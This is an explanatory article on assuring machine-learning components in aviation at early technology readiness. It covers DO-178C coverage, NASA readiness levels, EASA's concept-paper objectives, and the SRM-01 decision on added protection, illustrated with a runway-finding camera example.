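# Safety assurance objectives for machine-learning components at early technology readiness

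## What are safety assurance and technology readiness?

Safety assurance means producing evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Technology readiness measures how far a technology has progressed from a first idea towards a product in service. Both ideas predate modern machine learning, but they now apply to it because developers want to use machine-learning components in aircraft, air traffic control and other settings where an error can kill. A machine-learning component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the software and hardware that run it. Aviation regulators, especially the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), have started to list what a developer must show about such a component before anyone relies on it. Most components proposed for these uses are still research prototypes.

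### Assurance of ordinary software

A landing-gear warning can illustrate the vocabulary. It is a small program that reads an aircraft's height and wheel position, and sounds a horn when the aircraft is low and the wheels are still up.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition or object that could cause or contribute to an accident or incident. Here the hazard is a horn that stays silent while the aircraft descends with its wheels up. The effect would be a belly landing, with damage and perhaps injuries. Severity is how bad that effect would be, and likelihood is how often it will occur. Likelihood depends on how often crews forget to lower the wheels as well as how often the program fails. Safety risk is the combination of severity and likelihood. FAA staff plot the two on a matrix to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and they need not formally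 assess an effect whose probability is below 1 in 100 billion.

Assurance supplies the evidence behind such a judgement. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the assurance of machine learning as generating evidence that it is sufficiently safe for its intended use, and the description applies equally well to ordinary software. Whether a system is sufficiently safe depends on that use. For example, a horn that warns a pilot about landing with the wheels up is right at an airport but wrong when an amphibious aircraft lands on a lake, because the wheels should be up for a water landing.

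The evidence for aircraft software follows a standard, DO-178C. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the method in the preceding edition, DO-178B. A safety assessment of the whole system gives the software a level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines which objectives apply, and each objective states something the developer must show. At levels A to C, for example, the developer must show that the tests have run every statement in the program.

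A means of compliance is a method or body of evidence that an authority accepts as meeting a requirement. Those that EASA publishes are non-binding, according to its *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)*. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. A company may use another method, but it must prove to the authority that it complies. DO-178C is influential because of this arrangement. Both the FAA and EASA accept it as a means of compliance for airborne software (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

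Much of the evidence under DO-178C consists of traces from requirements to code and tests. For example, developers trace the requirement "sound the horn below 500 feet if the wheels are up" to the line of code that makes the comparison and to the tests that check the result. But if a programmer adds a routine that mutes the horn during maintenance, and no requirement mentions it, no test drawn from the requirements will run it. Developers therefore also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercise. If the tests show that every intended function works, and they reach all of the code, the software is much less likely to contain a function that nobody intended.

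Coverage measures vary in strictness. The weakest, statement coverage, is satisfied by one test with the aircraft low and the wheels up, which runs the warning line and sounds the horn. The same test would pass if the programmer had typed "or" in place of "and", an error that would make the horn sound throughout the cruise and on every normal approach. Level A software has to meet a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the horn: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up.

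In general, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report decisions with more than 36 conditions in real airborne code. For 36 conditions, trying every combination at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years, while the stricter coverage measure could need as few as 37 tests. Coverage is still a substitute for an objective test measure of software quality. Hayhurst and colleagues concede that nobody had managed to define one, and they give this as one reason the industry relies on coverage.

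### Why machine learning fits this method badly

Suppose a camera and a neural network replace the sensor on the wheels. A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units, or neurons, with numerical weights on the links between them. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what lowered wheels look like in rain or at dusk, so engineers collect pictures, label each one "up" or "down", and run a training algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network makes few errors.

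Tracing stops working in a trained network. All the weights together implement the requirement "recognise lowered wheels", so an inspector who reads a single weight learns nothing about its purpose. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the data encode the requirements. A condition missing from the pictures, such as snow, is therefore also missing from the specification. The main problem is that a trained model lacks a line of reasoning that one person wrote and another can check. Randomness is a lesser problem, since Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs.

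Coverage fails for a different reason. The horn program has branches that a test may miss, but in a typical network every picture passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early study of how to test neural networks, reports that ten random inputs exercised every line of code for all fifteen networks it compared. It proposed counting neurons instead of lines, where a neuron is covered once its output passes a chosen threshold. The same ten inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and 1.5% or less in three networks for recognising everyday images.

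That looked like a more discriminating measure, but it did not work well for every network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports 100% neuron coverage from just two inputs on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Coverage evidently depends heavily on the network and the threshold. A deeper problem would remain even with a better threshold, because a neuron that no test has activated does not point to a particular behaviour, whereas a line of code that no test has run is a definite place to look for a forgotten maintenance routine. A network with full coverage may also still misjudge the wheels in low sun.

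The order of work differs too. Ashmore and colleagues describe four stages of machine-learning development: managing data, training a model, verifying it on separate data, and deploying it. If the model performs poorly in verification, the team goes back to collect more data or train it again. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) contrasts this loop with aviation standards, which rely on documents and fixed gates between phases. Teams also tend to train models on powerful computers with tools that may not suit an aircraft. They then move the finished model to a small onboard processor, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this can introduce subtle discrepancies.

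A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, reviewed the existing rulebooks in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, found traditional methods insufficient on their own. A US government project that ran from 2021 to 2024 recommended new standards specific to AI in *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026). The joint committee's machine-learning standard, ED-324, has taken longer than the industry hoped. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected a first release in mid-2026 that would cover only levels C and D, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development in its June annual report. Meanwhile, EASA has written its own objectives, which focus on the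 data and the training process.

### The nine technology readiness levels

Technology maturity is usually measured on a scale developed by NASA, the US space agency. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974. The agency did not formally define the levels until 1989, and it expanded the scale to nine in the 1990s. John Mankins of NASA described the nine levels in a 1995 white paper, and the National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008) reprints a summary with an example for each. The lines below condense that summary and the fuller definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

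| Level | What the developers have achieved | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have observed basic principles and reported them. | Research |
| 2 | They have formulated a practical application, which is still speculative. | Research |
| 3 | Experiments or simulations have confirmed the critical function (proof of concept). | Research |
| 4 | The basic pieces work together in a laboratory. | Demonstration |
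| 5 | The pieces work together in a simulated or fairly realistic environment. | Demonstration |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment, on realistic problems at full scale. | Demonstration |
| 7 | A prototype with all its key functions works in the real operating environment. | Deployment |
| 8 | The final product, in its final configuration, has passed its tests. | Deployment |
| 9 | The final product has operated successfully in actual use. | Deployment |

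The three groups are a convenience, and projects draw the boundaries differently. NASA aeronautics work generally moves from fundamental research to systems research at level 3 or 4, though there is no firm rule. In the *TRA Guide*, a handbook on readiness assessment from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), product development begins at level 6 or, preferably, 7. The definitions also vary. NASA's current table uses "operational environment" in its heading for level 6 but "relevant environment" in its hardware description for the same level, as Mankins and GAO do. That could be the difference between a flight simulator and an actual flight, so a claim to have reached level 6 does not by itself show how realistic the testing was.

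A technology's readiness level is also specific to how it is used. NASA gives the example of fuel cells, which were at level 9 on the space shuttle. An engineer's idea for a major improvement to them would start at level 1. GAO similarly wants a new evaluation when a program depends on an established technology in a new way. By the same logic, an image-recognition model used for years in phones would not be at level 9 when first used in a cockpit.

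A readiness level measures a technology's maturity, not its safety. NASA's exit criterion from level 4 to level 8 is essentially that documented test results agree with predictions. If developers predict that the wheel-recognising network will make one error in every hundred landings, and tests find that rate, the results agree with the prediction but the network is still nowhere near good enough to fly. Conversely, a level 3 prototype that sorts recorded pictures in a laboratory endangers nobody, whatever its error rate. GAO cautions that a readiness assessment does not assign a risk level to a project. GAO is mainly concerned with cost, schedule and performance, but the caution also applies to harm to people.

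The scale also does not indicate how close a technology is to approval. EUROCAE's *Call for Experts* (2026) criticizes readiness scales in general for covering technological or manufacturing maturity but not certifiability. A new working group is drafting a Certification Readiness Level to fill this gap. EUROCAE's *WG 135* gives June 2028 as the target publication date.

### Approval objectives and unfinished systems

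Approval objectives are written for a finished system. The authority wants evidence about a fixed component, on known hardware, under stated conditions. A research team at level 3 or 4 of NASA's technology readiness scale doesn't yet have a final configuration or completed verification, since a project doesn't reach these until level 8.

A team at early technology readiness usually has no final hardware. It runs its model on laboratory computers, so it cannot yet show that the model will behave the same way on the processor used in flight. Early approval evidence may also not remain valid, because under EASA's approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a developer who makes any change of platform must work out which objectives to reassess. Data are also scarce. Ashmore and colleagues point out that collecting samples of some situations is too expensive, too slow or dangerous, and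 collecting images of a real belly landing for a landing-gear camera would be all three. The requirements are still changing too. GAO describes technology development as an iterative phase in which developers test whether an idea is viable while they refine what users need. Until the requirements settle, the team can do little to show that a component meets them.

Safety assurance is difficult even when the stakes are low. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, tried out an assurance scheme on Air Sight, an experimental system that identifies military and civilian vehicles in images from surveillance aircraft. They aimed only for level D, where a failure has minor effects. Some of the image records still lacked details of lighting and weather, and the team had no structured process for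 updating the system after approval, which they attributed to its experimental nature. Their scheme reflects such shortfalls in a lower score out of 100. The score is informative for developers, but because it is a weighted total, good results in one activity can make up for a missing process in another, which a regulator's list of separate objectives does not allow.

Postponing all assurance until level 8 would not solve the problem either, because some evidence is easiest to gather years before the rest can exist. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that verification accompanies every development activity because testing quality into software at the end is impractical. This matters even more when data replace written requirements. If a team photographs wheels at level 3 without recording the weather, it will still lack that record at level 8 and may have to take the pictures again.

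## What must be shown about a machine-learning component before approval?

EASA sets out its objectives in a concept paper on machine learning. The second edition, Issue 02, dates from March 2024. The paper is for applicants, the companies and other organisations that seek approval for a product or service, and it covers aircraft, air traffic control, maintenance, training and airports. Most of it concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the wheel-recognising network does. The developer must freeze the model before approval, so the paper does not cover networks that keep adjusting their weights in service.

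EASA calls the machine-learning component the AI/ML constituent. For the landing-gear camera, it would include the network, the program that crops and brightens each picture beforehand, and the program that turns the network's score into "up" or "down". The horn and the rest of the warning system are ordinary equipment, and existing standards cover them.

### The four building blocks

EASA sorts its objectives into four building blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors for AI, and AI safety risk mitigation. Every applicant must complete the full trustworthiness analysis. The depth of the other three can vary with the system's authority and the consequences of failure.

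Trustworthiness analysis begins with a concept of operations, in which the applicant lists the people who will use the system, their tasks and the conditions in which they will work. The applicant must also cover situations where the system performs badly. For the landing-gear camera, the applicant would describe what the pilots do if mud covers the lens. The applicant then classifies the system by AI level. A camera that only informs the pilots would be at Level 1, while one that could lower the wheels by itself under the pilots' full oversight would be at Level 2.

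The applicant next assesses safety, security and ethics. In the usual safety assessment, engineers calculate failure probabilities for hardware but rely on development assurance to make software errors sufficiently unlikely. Machine learning complicates this because a trained network will misjudge some pictures even if every line of its code is correct. EASA therefore wants the applicant to define performance measures for the component, identify the sources of uncertainty, and work out what happens when an input lies outside the conditions the component was designed for. The risk should be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system, so the camera would have to be at least as safe as the wheel sensor it replaces. That is demanding because low sun and rain hardly affect a simple sensor.

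The security assessment covers threats such as an attacker who changes the labels on the training pictures. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists eight ethics objectives, on matters including personal data, unfair bias, environmental impact and the loss of skills. Most have little bearing on a landing-gear camera, but the loss of skills could matter, because pilots who have had the camera for years may get out of the habit of checking the wheels themselves.

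AI assurance is the most technical block, and learning assurance is its core. EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, perform well on new data (generalisation) and cope with adverse conditions (robustness). The block also covers explanations for engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, and the recording of data in service.

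The human factors block concerns the people who use the system in operation. EASA treats explanations for them separately because their needs are so different from those of, for example, an accident investigator, who may spend weeks on a detailed record of the network's calculations. A pilot at 300 feet needs to know almost at once whether the camera has a clear view of the wheels. The block also covers the division of work between people and the system, interface design, and the handling of errors and failures.

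Safety risk mitigation addresses the remaining risk. EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to satisfy every objective on AI assurance and human factors. Under the block's two objectives, SRM-01 and SRM-02, the applicant decides whether an added layer of protection is necessary and, if so, provides it.

EASA does not expect the industry to meet all the objectives yet. Issue 02 says that current technology may not be good enough for some of them. It also says that some of the harder ones still lack a means of compliance at the highest levels of criticality, so EASA will at first accept only less critical applications.

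### The W-shaped development process

Conventional aviation development follows a V-shaped process. Developers work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. Learning assurance follows a W-shaped process because developers verify the model twice, first on their own computers after training and again on the hardware that will run it in service. Teams developing the conventional parts of the system still follow the V.

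The developers first decide which of the warning system's requirements the component must fulfil, such as recognising lowered wheels within half a second. They also define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the component is meant to work. The ODD needs more detail than the operating conditions of the whole system. "Approaches by day and night, including in rain" might be enough for the warning system, but the component also needs ranges for brightness, sun angle and dirt on the lens. They then write data quality requirements, which cover the origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness and representativeness of the data.

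Defining the ODD in advance can be very hard. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, explain that the range of a single parameter is often obvious, while the relations between parameters can be almost impossible to state beforehand, for example where they depend on the weather. They propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. In their method each recorded situation *i* gives any new situation *x* a closeness score αᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1, which falls as *x* moves away from the recorded one. The scores combine as

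α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)),

and *x* belongs to the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a chosen threshold. If two recorded landings each give a new landing a score of 0.5, for instance, the combined score is 0.75. The developers may also have examples that they know to be outside the ODD. If one of these scores too high, the method narrows the reach of the recorded situations that contribute most, and repeats this until every such example is safely below the threshold.

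Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and one real aviation case. It gives the same answer regardless of data order and remains usable with few samples, which should suit early projects. But an operational design domain (ODD) derived only from data has the same gaps as the data, such as a lack of pictures taken in snow. The method therefore seems most useful for comparing the derived ODD with the conditions in a team's concept of operations, to see which data the team still has to collect.

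Data management comes next. The developers collect pictures that match the ODD, label them, prepare them for the algorithm and divide them into three sets. They train the model on the first (the training set), use the second (the validation set) to compare candidate models, and hold back the third (the test set) for verification. A camera takes many nearly identical pictures during one landing, and if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the network can pass the test partly by recognising landings it was trained on. Developers can avoid this by putting all the pictures from one landing, or from one aircraft, in the same set.

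Before training starts, the developers select the type of model, the training algorithm, the performance measures and the tools. They also set a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model should perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. During training, they run the algorithm and compare the resulting models on the validation set. They record the settings and results so that somebody else can follow how they arrived at the final model.

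Learning verification completes the first half of the W. The developers measure the trained model's performance on the test set and check it against the component's requirements. They also examine whether a small change in a picture, such as a slight shift in brightness, alters the model's output, and how the model behaves in adverse conditions. If the model fails, they return to an earlier step. Unlike in ordinary software testing, each time the developers use the test results to improve the model, the test set becomes a little less independent of it, and eventually they need new pictures.

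The second half begins with implementation. The developers convert the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs in service. To fit it on a processor small enough for an aircraft, they may have to remove some weights or store them less precisely, and either change can alter the network's outputs. They write the surrounding code under the usual software standards. Then they repeat the main performance and robustness tests on the target hardware, look for differences from the trained model, and integrate the result with the rest of the component. They also check timing at this stage, because a network that runs quickly on a laboratory computer may be too slow on the aircraft.

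At the end, the developers verify the whole component against the requirements from the first step, and people independent of the development verify that the team managed the data and the learning properly throughout. The independent verification can finish only after the inference model has passed its tests on the target hardware, because a failure there might mean the team needs different data. A research project with no target hardware therefore cannot complete this verification, however carefully it has documented its data.

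### The families of objectives

Each objective has a code that shows its family. The table uses the codes in Issue 02 and paraphrases the objectives. The last column lists the families whose results an applicant needs to complete the work.

| Family | What the applicant must show | Example | What it presupposes | Needs results from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO (characterisation) | Who will use the system, for what and under which conditions | CO-04: document the concept of operations | An intended use; for some objectives, a complete system design | None |
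| CL (classification) | How much authority the system has | CL-01: assign an AI level and justify it | A division of tasks between people and system | CO |
| SA (safety assessment) | That the system is safe enough with machine learning in it | SA-01: assess safety, including what machine learning changes | A system architecture and, by the end, measured performance | CO, DA, LM, IMP |
| IS (information security) | That attacks will not make the system unsafe | IS-01: identify security risks that affect safety | Known data sources and connections to other systems | CO, SA |
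| ET (ethics) | That the effects on people and society are acceptable | ET-03: protect personal data | Known users and data | CO |
| DA (development assurance) | That the component has complete and correct requirements | DA-03: define the parameters of the ODD | System requirements that apply to the component | CO, SA |
| DM (data management) | That the data suit the intended use | DM-01: collect data that match the ODD | An ODD and data quality requirements | DA |
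| LM (learning management) | That training was sound and the model performs as required | LM-04: provide generalisation bounds | A chosen type of model and prepared data | DA, DM |
| IMP (implementation) | That the model still performs as required on its final hardware | IMP-01: write requirements for the implementation | A trained model and target hardware | DA, DM, LM |
| EXP (explainability) | That people can obtain the explanations they need | EXP-01: list those, other than end users, who need explanations | Known users and, for later objectives, a working model | CO, LM |
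| HF (human factors) | That people and the system can work together safely | HF-01: enable the system to represent the current situation | An interface and, for many objectives, at least Level 2 | CO, CL |
| SRM (safety risk mitigation) | That the residual risk is acceptable | SRM-01: decide whether an added layer of protection is necessary | Plans for the other three building blocks | All the others |

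An applicant cannot meet the objectives in this table strictly in order. An early safety assessment sets the component's development assurance level and safety requirements, which the applicant then uses to meet the DA objectives. The final safety assessment later takes into account the trained model's measured performance. If tests show the camera mistaking shadows for lowered wheels, for example, the designers may add a second sensor, which changes the architecture and therefore some of the component's requirements. SA-01 therefore stays open from near the start of a project almost to its end. EASA also expects safety assessment to continue in service, so the applicant has to decide in advance what data the system will record.

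Objectives in one family can also need very different inputs. CO-01 requires a list of the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, which a team can write before training a model. CO-06 requires the team to break the system's functions down to the lowest level and allocate each one to a part of the design. A laboratory prototype that sorts recorded pictures has no complete system around it, so its developers can do this only for an imagined product. Counting objectives by family can therefore make a project look more or less advanced than it is.

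The objectives do not set acceptance thresholds. Issue 02 does not fix an acceptable error rate for a landing-gear camera or any other application, so the applicant has to derive one from the safety assessment. The objectives also differ in difficulty. For CO-05, on end-user input, EASA expects the applicant to involve end users' representatives from planning through to approval and to document this, which any well-organised team can do. LM-04 is harder to meet because it requires a mathematical statement about performance on unseen data. EASA itself says that methods of meeting it for unsupervised learning are immature.

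The order of these dependencies also affects how authorities and developers should begin their discussions. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask about a system's intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring plans before they discuss a detailed approval route. It also recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges to avoid late surprises. A research team could answer the questions about function, limits and data sources reasonably well, but its validation evidence would still be provisional.

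### Legal status in late 2026

The concept papers and the proposed rules are not binding by themselves, and the industry standard is unfinished. Issue 02 presents its objectives as a first usable set, not as definitive guidance, and EASA says that nothing in the paper guarantees final approval. The paper can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document for settling an unusual technical point with one applicant.

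A special condition has more force because it binds the applicant when EASA includes it in the certification basis of a particular product. EASA uses special conditions to add requirements for a novel feature that its existing specifications do not cover. It issued one for machine learning, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, in final form on 19 April 2022. It requires the use of the first concept paper, from December 2021, which covered only Level 1. A developer may therefore be bound by an older and shorter list of objectives while the newer lists remain advisory.

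EASA published the proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or stored knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA still described it as a proposal in September. It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap.

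Readers should cite an objective's code together with the issue it comes from, because EASA reorganises its objectives between issues. Waller, who represents EASA in Southeast Asia, shows plans to keep some of the ethics objectives unchanged and move the contents of others, such as over-reliance on the system, which would go to human factors. The building blocks may change too. EASA's September 2026 paper arranges the framework under AI assurance, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics, and does not list safety risk mitigation (SRM) as a separate theme. This list is only a summary, so it does not establish that EASA has dropped the two SRM objectives.

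The formal rules are coming in two stages. EASA published the first Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for AI at Levels 1 and 2, and covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning or generative AI, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this general framework into the regulations for individual parts of aviation. The regulations EASA has listed for amendment include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes. On 10 September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and that EASA had yet to respond to them or issue the second proposal.

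NPA 2025-07 is also EASA's response to the EU AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. The act sets requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft equipment only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that regulators must take them into account when they write aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. EASA intends the proposal to support the aviation domains named in that article first and others later.

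*Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval to changes in the AI rules in June 2026. The deadline for applying the act's rules on high-risk AI in regulated products has moved to 2 August 2028, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. This date affects aviation indirectly, because developers will have to comply with whatever EASA and the European Commission eventually adopt.

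The industry standard will have the same text under two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Existing standards cover whole systems and individual items of software and hardware. A trained model fits neither category, because developers cannot trace it to requirements as they do with ordinary code. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is meant to fill this gap with a development process for the machine-learning component, which would sit between the system and item levels. It covers supervised learning with a frozen model and leaves out human factors and information security, so even when finished it would address only part of EASA's list.

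The standard is already behind schedule and drew about 1,800 comments in a first ballot in 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, with supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning expected by mid-2027. The standard would not be compulsory once published, but EASA and the FAA could accept it as a means of compliance, as they have with DO-178C.

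Even then, the standard and EASA's guidance might not match exactly. Air traffic software has its own assurance levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. The 2025 draft of ED-324 extends to level 2, but EASA says in Issue 02 that it will not initially accept machine-learning components at levels 1 or 2. Unless one of the texts changes, a developer could follow the standard completely and still have a level 2 component that EASA will not yet approve.

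## What do the safety risk mitigation objectives require, and when do they apply?

Safety risk mitigation is the smallest of EASA's four building blocks, with only two objectives. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether its coverage of learning assurance and explainability is sufficient, or whether the system needs an "additional dedicated layer of protection" to deal with the residual risk. Residual risk is the risk left after accounting for all the other planned assurance work. SRM-02 requires the applicant to put that layer in place, and applies only if the layer is needed.

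In Issue 02, EASA gives two reasons for the block. The "black box" problem can make it impractical to fully cover the learning assurance and explainability objectives, and AI is new to aviation, so developers should take precautions until the industry has experience of it in service. These reasons can lead to different conclusions about whether a system needs extra protection. A landing-gear camera that met every learning assurance and explainability objective would need none under the first reason, but might still need some during its first years in service under the second.

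EASA's guidance on SRM-01 reflects both reasons. The applicant should consider its coverage of explainability and learning assurance, any relevant service experience, the AI level, and how critical the component is. An added layer is more likely to be necessary when the AI level is higher or the function is more critical. The applicant should also review the qualitative parts of its analysis, such as an expert's opinion that a set of pictures is representative. EASA does not say how to weigh these considerations and does not define an acceptable residual risk.

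For SRM-02, EASA suggests a monitor that checks the component's output and, if necessary, disables the system and hands over to a conventional backup. Where relevant, users may also be able to switch the function off, so that wrong outputs do not distract them. The applicant must include the added layer in the safety assessment and, if necessary, give it safety requirements, which may include independence from the machine-learning component. For example, a monitor that relied on the same camera as the component would not help if mud covered the lens.

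SRM-01 refers to reducing risk, which is a better guide to what the layer has to achieve than EASA's stated aim for the block. That aim is to make unintended or unexplainable outputs from the component as improbable as practicable. It does not quite fit EASA's main example, a monitor, which stops some of the network's errors from doing harm but does not reduce how many it makes.

### Changes between the versions

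EASA included both objectives in Issue 01, in December 2021, and changed almost nothing in Issue 02. It replaced an "if" with "whether" and spelled out "safety risk mitigation", which was still abbreviated to SRM in the headings of the consultation draft. The suggested means of compliance are also practically the same. The objectives have mattered to applicants for some time, since EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reports that the agency was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

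The objectives changed less between Issue 01 and Issue 02 than the rest of the concept paper did. Issue 02 added Level 2 systems and split explainability, previously its own building block, between AI assurance and human factors. SRM-01 still refers to the old learning assurance and explainability blocks. On a literal reading, an added layer could therefore make up for a gap in the explanations that pilots receive, but not for a confusing display, even though both now belong to human factors.

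Proposed Issue 03 may change the purpose of the safety risk mitigation block. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the issue's opening chapters, describes the block as managing the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. That would shift the emphasis from gaps in the evidence to the lack of a person who could intervene, which would fit the extension to Level 3 that EASA (2026) announced with Issue 03. However, the post summarises the block in a single phrase and does not quote SRM-01, so it is weak evidence that the objective itself has changed.

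Even if SRM-01 keeps its wording, Issue 03 would change the list of objectives whose coverage the applicant has to judge. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Issue 03 splits LM-04, the objective on generalisation bounds, into one objective for a bound derived in advance from theory and another for generalisation verified afterwards. Theoretical bounds for large neural networks are still too loose to satisfy the first objective, so many applicants will fall short there however good their data are.

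The difficulty of the second objective depends on the application. The networks in the same study advise pilots on avoiding collisions, and their inputs form a finite grid. One part of the horizontal system has only 53,792 input points, so the researchers could check the answer at every point. They could not check every possible input to a camera-based system, because even a 100-by-100-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

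Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists safety risk mitigation, alongside explainability and technical robustness, among the elements of the framework in NPA 2025-07, so the topic has carried over from the concept papers to the proposed rules. The list does not show whether the same two objectives carried over as well, so an analysis written for SRM-01 may not satisfy the proposed rules.

### Shortfalls that an added layer can make up for

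EASA states in both issues that safety risk mitigation is solely for partial coverage of the explainability and learning assurance objectives, not to compensate for gaps in the trustworthiness analysis. It gives safety assessment, information security and ethics as examples of what that analysis contains. The analysis also includes the concept of operations and the choice of AI level, so the exclusion should cover gaps in those too.

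EASA does not explain the exclusion, but there are good reasons for it. The applicant uses the safety assessment to judge how large the residual risk is and whether the added layer reduces it enough, so an incomplete assessment leaves no sound basis for either judgement. For ethics, a monitor that catches wrong outputs does not prevent the misuse of personal data. For security, an attacker who can tamper with the network may be able to tamper with the monitor as well.

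The exclusion only limits what the applicant may claim. For example, a safety assessment might show that the network's measured error rate is too high and that the aircraft needs a second sensor. The applicant may add the sensor as an ordinary part of the design, and it helps meet SA-01, the safety assessment objective. But the applicant may not offer the sensor as compensation for an unfinished safety assessment.

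Mitigation also seems to be limited within learning assurance and explainability, since EASA's argument concerns objectives that are impractical to cover fully, for example because no team can photograph every kind of fog. EASA seems unlikely to accept a monitor in place of labels that a team could produce but hasn't yet. It will also not initially accept a machine-learning component that contains items at development assurance level A or B, which cover the most critical uses, whatever protection surrounds the component.

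### A decision procedure for SRM-01

EASA leaves the method to the applicant. One workable procedure has six steps:

1. List the learning assurance and explainability objectives that apply.
2. Record how far the evidence covers each one, and under which conditions it is thin.
3. State the residual risk: what could go wrong because of the gaps, how often and with what effect.
4. Judge whether that risk is acceptable, using the limits from the safety assessment.
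5. If it is not acceptable, choose a measure that addresses the gap.
6. Reassess the system with the measure in place.

In this invented example, a company is developing a runway finder. A camera in the aircraft's nose films the approach, a neural network picks out the runway, and a display outlines it for the pilots. The pilots make all the decisions, so the system is at Level 1. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers daytime approaches with a visibility of at least 500 metres, which includes some fog. The company has recorded 600 approaches, but only nine were in fog, all at the same airport. It has kept three of the nine for the test set.

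For the first two steps, the company might draw up a table like the one below. It lists selected objectives, with SA-01 added for contrast. Codes are from Issue 02 unless marked otherwise.

| Objective | Coverage in clear weather | Coverage in fog | Could an added layer compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM-01: collect data that match the ODD | Good: 591 approaches at 40 airports | Poor: nine approaches at one airport | Yes |
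| LM-04: provide generalisation bounds | Partial: the bound is loose | None of any practical use | Yes |
| LM-10: verify the model against its requirements | Good | Weak: three test approaches, all successful | Yes |
| EXP-13 in Issue 01: indicate how reliable an output is | Good: low confidence scores go with errors | Unknown: too few cases to check the scores | Yes |
| SA-01: assess the safety of the system | Complete | Complete, with fog listed as a hazard | No |

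The third step is to state the residual risk. In fog, the network might outline a taxiway or a road instead of the runway, and the crew might line up with it and notice too late. The three successful tests are little comfort. A network that was wrong on one foggy approach in three would still pass all three tests about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. The company can write the risk for each approach as

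P(fog) × P(wrong outline in fog) × P(crew does not notice in time).

Suppose one approach in 50 is in fog and crews would miss a wrong outline one time in ten. The safety assessment allows a crew to miss a wrong outline in fog once in 100,000 approaches. The network may be wrong on at most one foggy approach in 200, because 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

The fourth step is to judge whether the evidence supports that figure. Three tests cannot support it, and the company would need hundreds of foggy test approaches at many airports to come close. It has no service experience to add. The low AI level counts in its favour, but the calculation already assumes that the crew will catch nine out of ten errors. The company should therefore conclude that it needs an added layer for fog.

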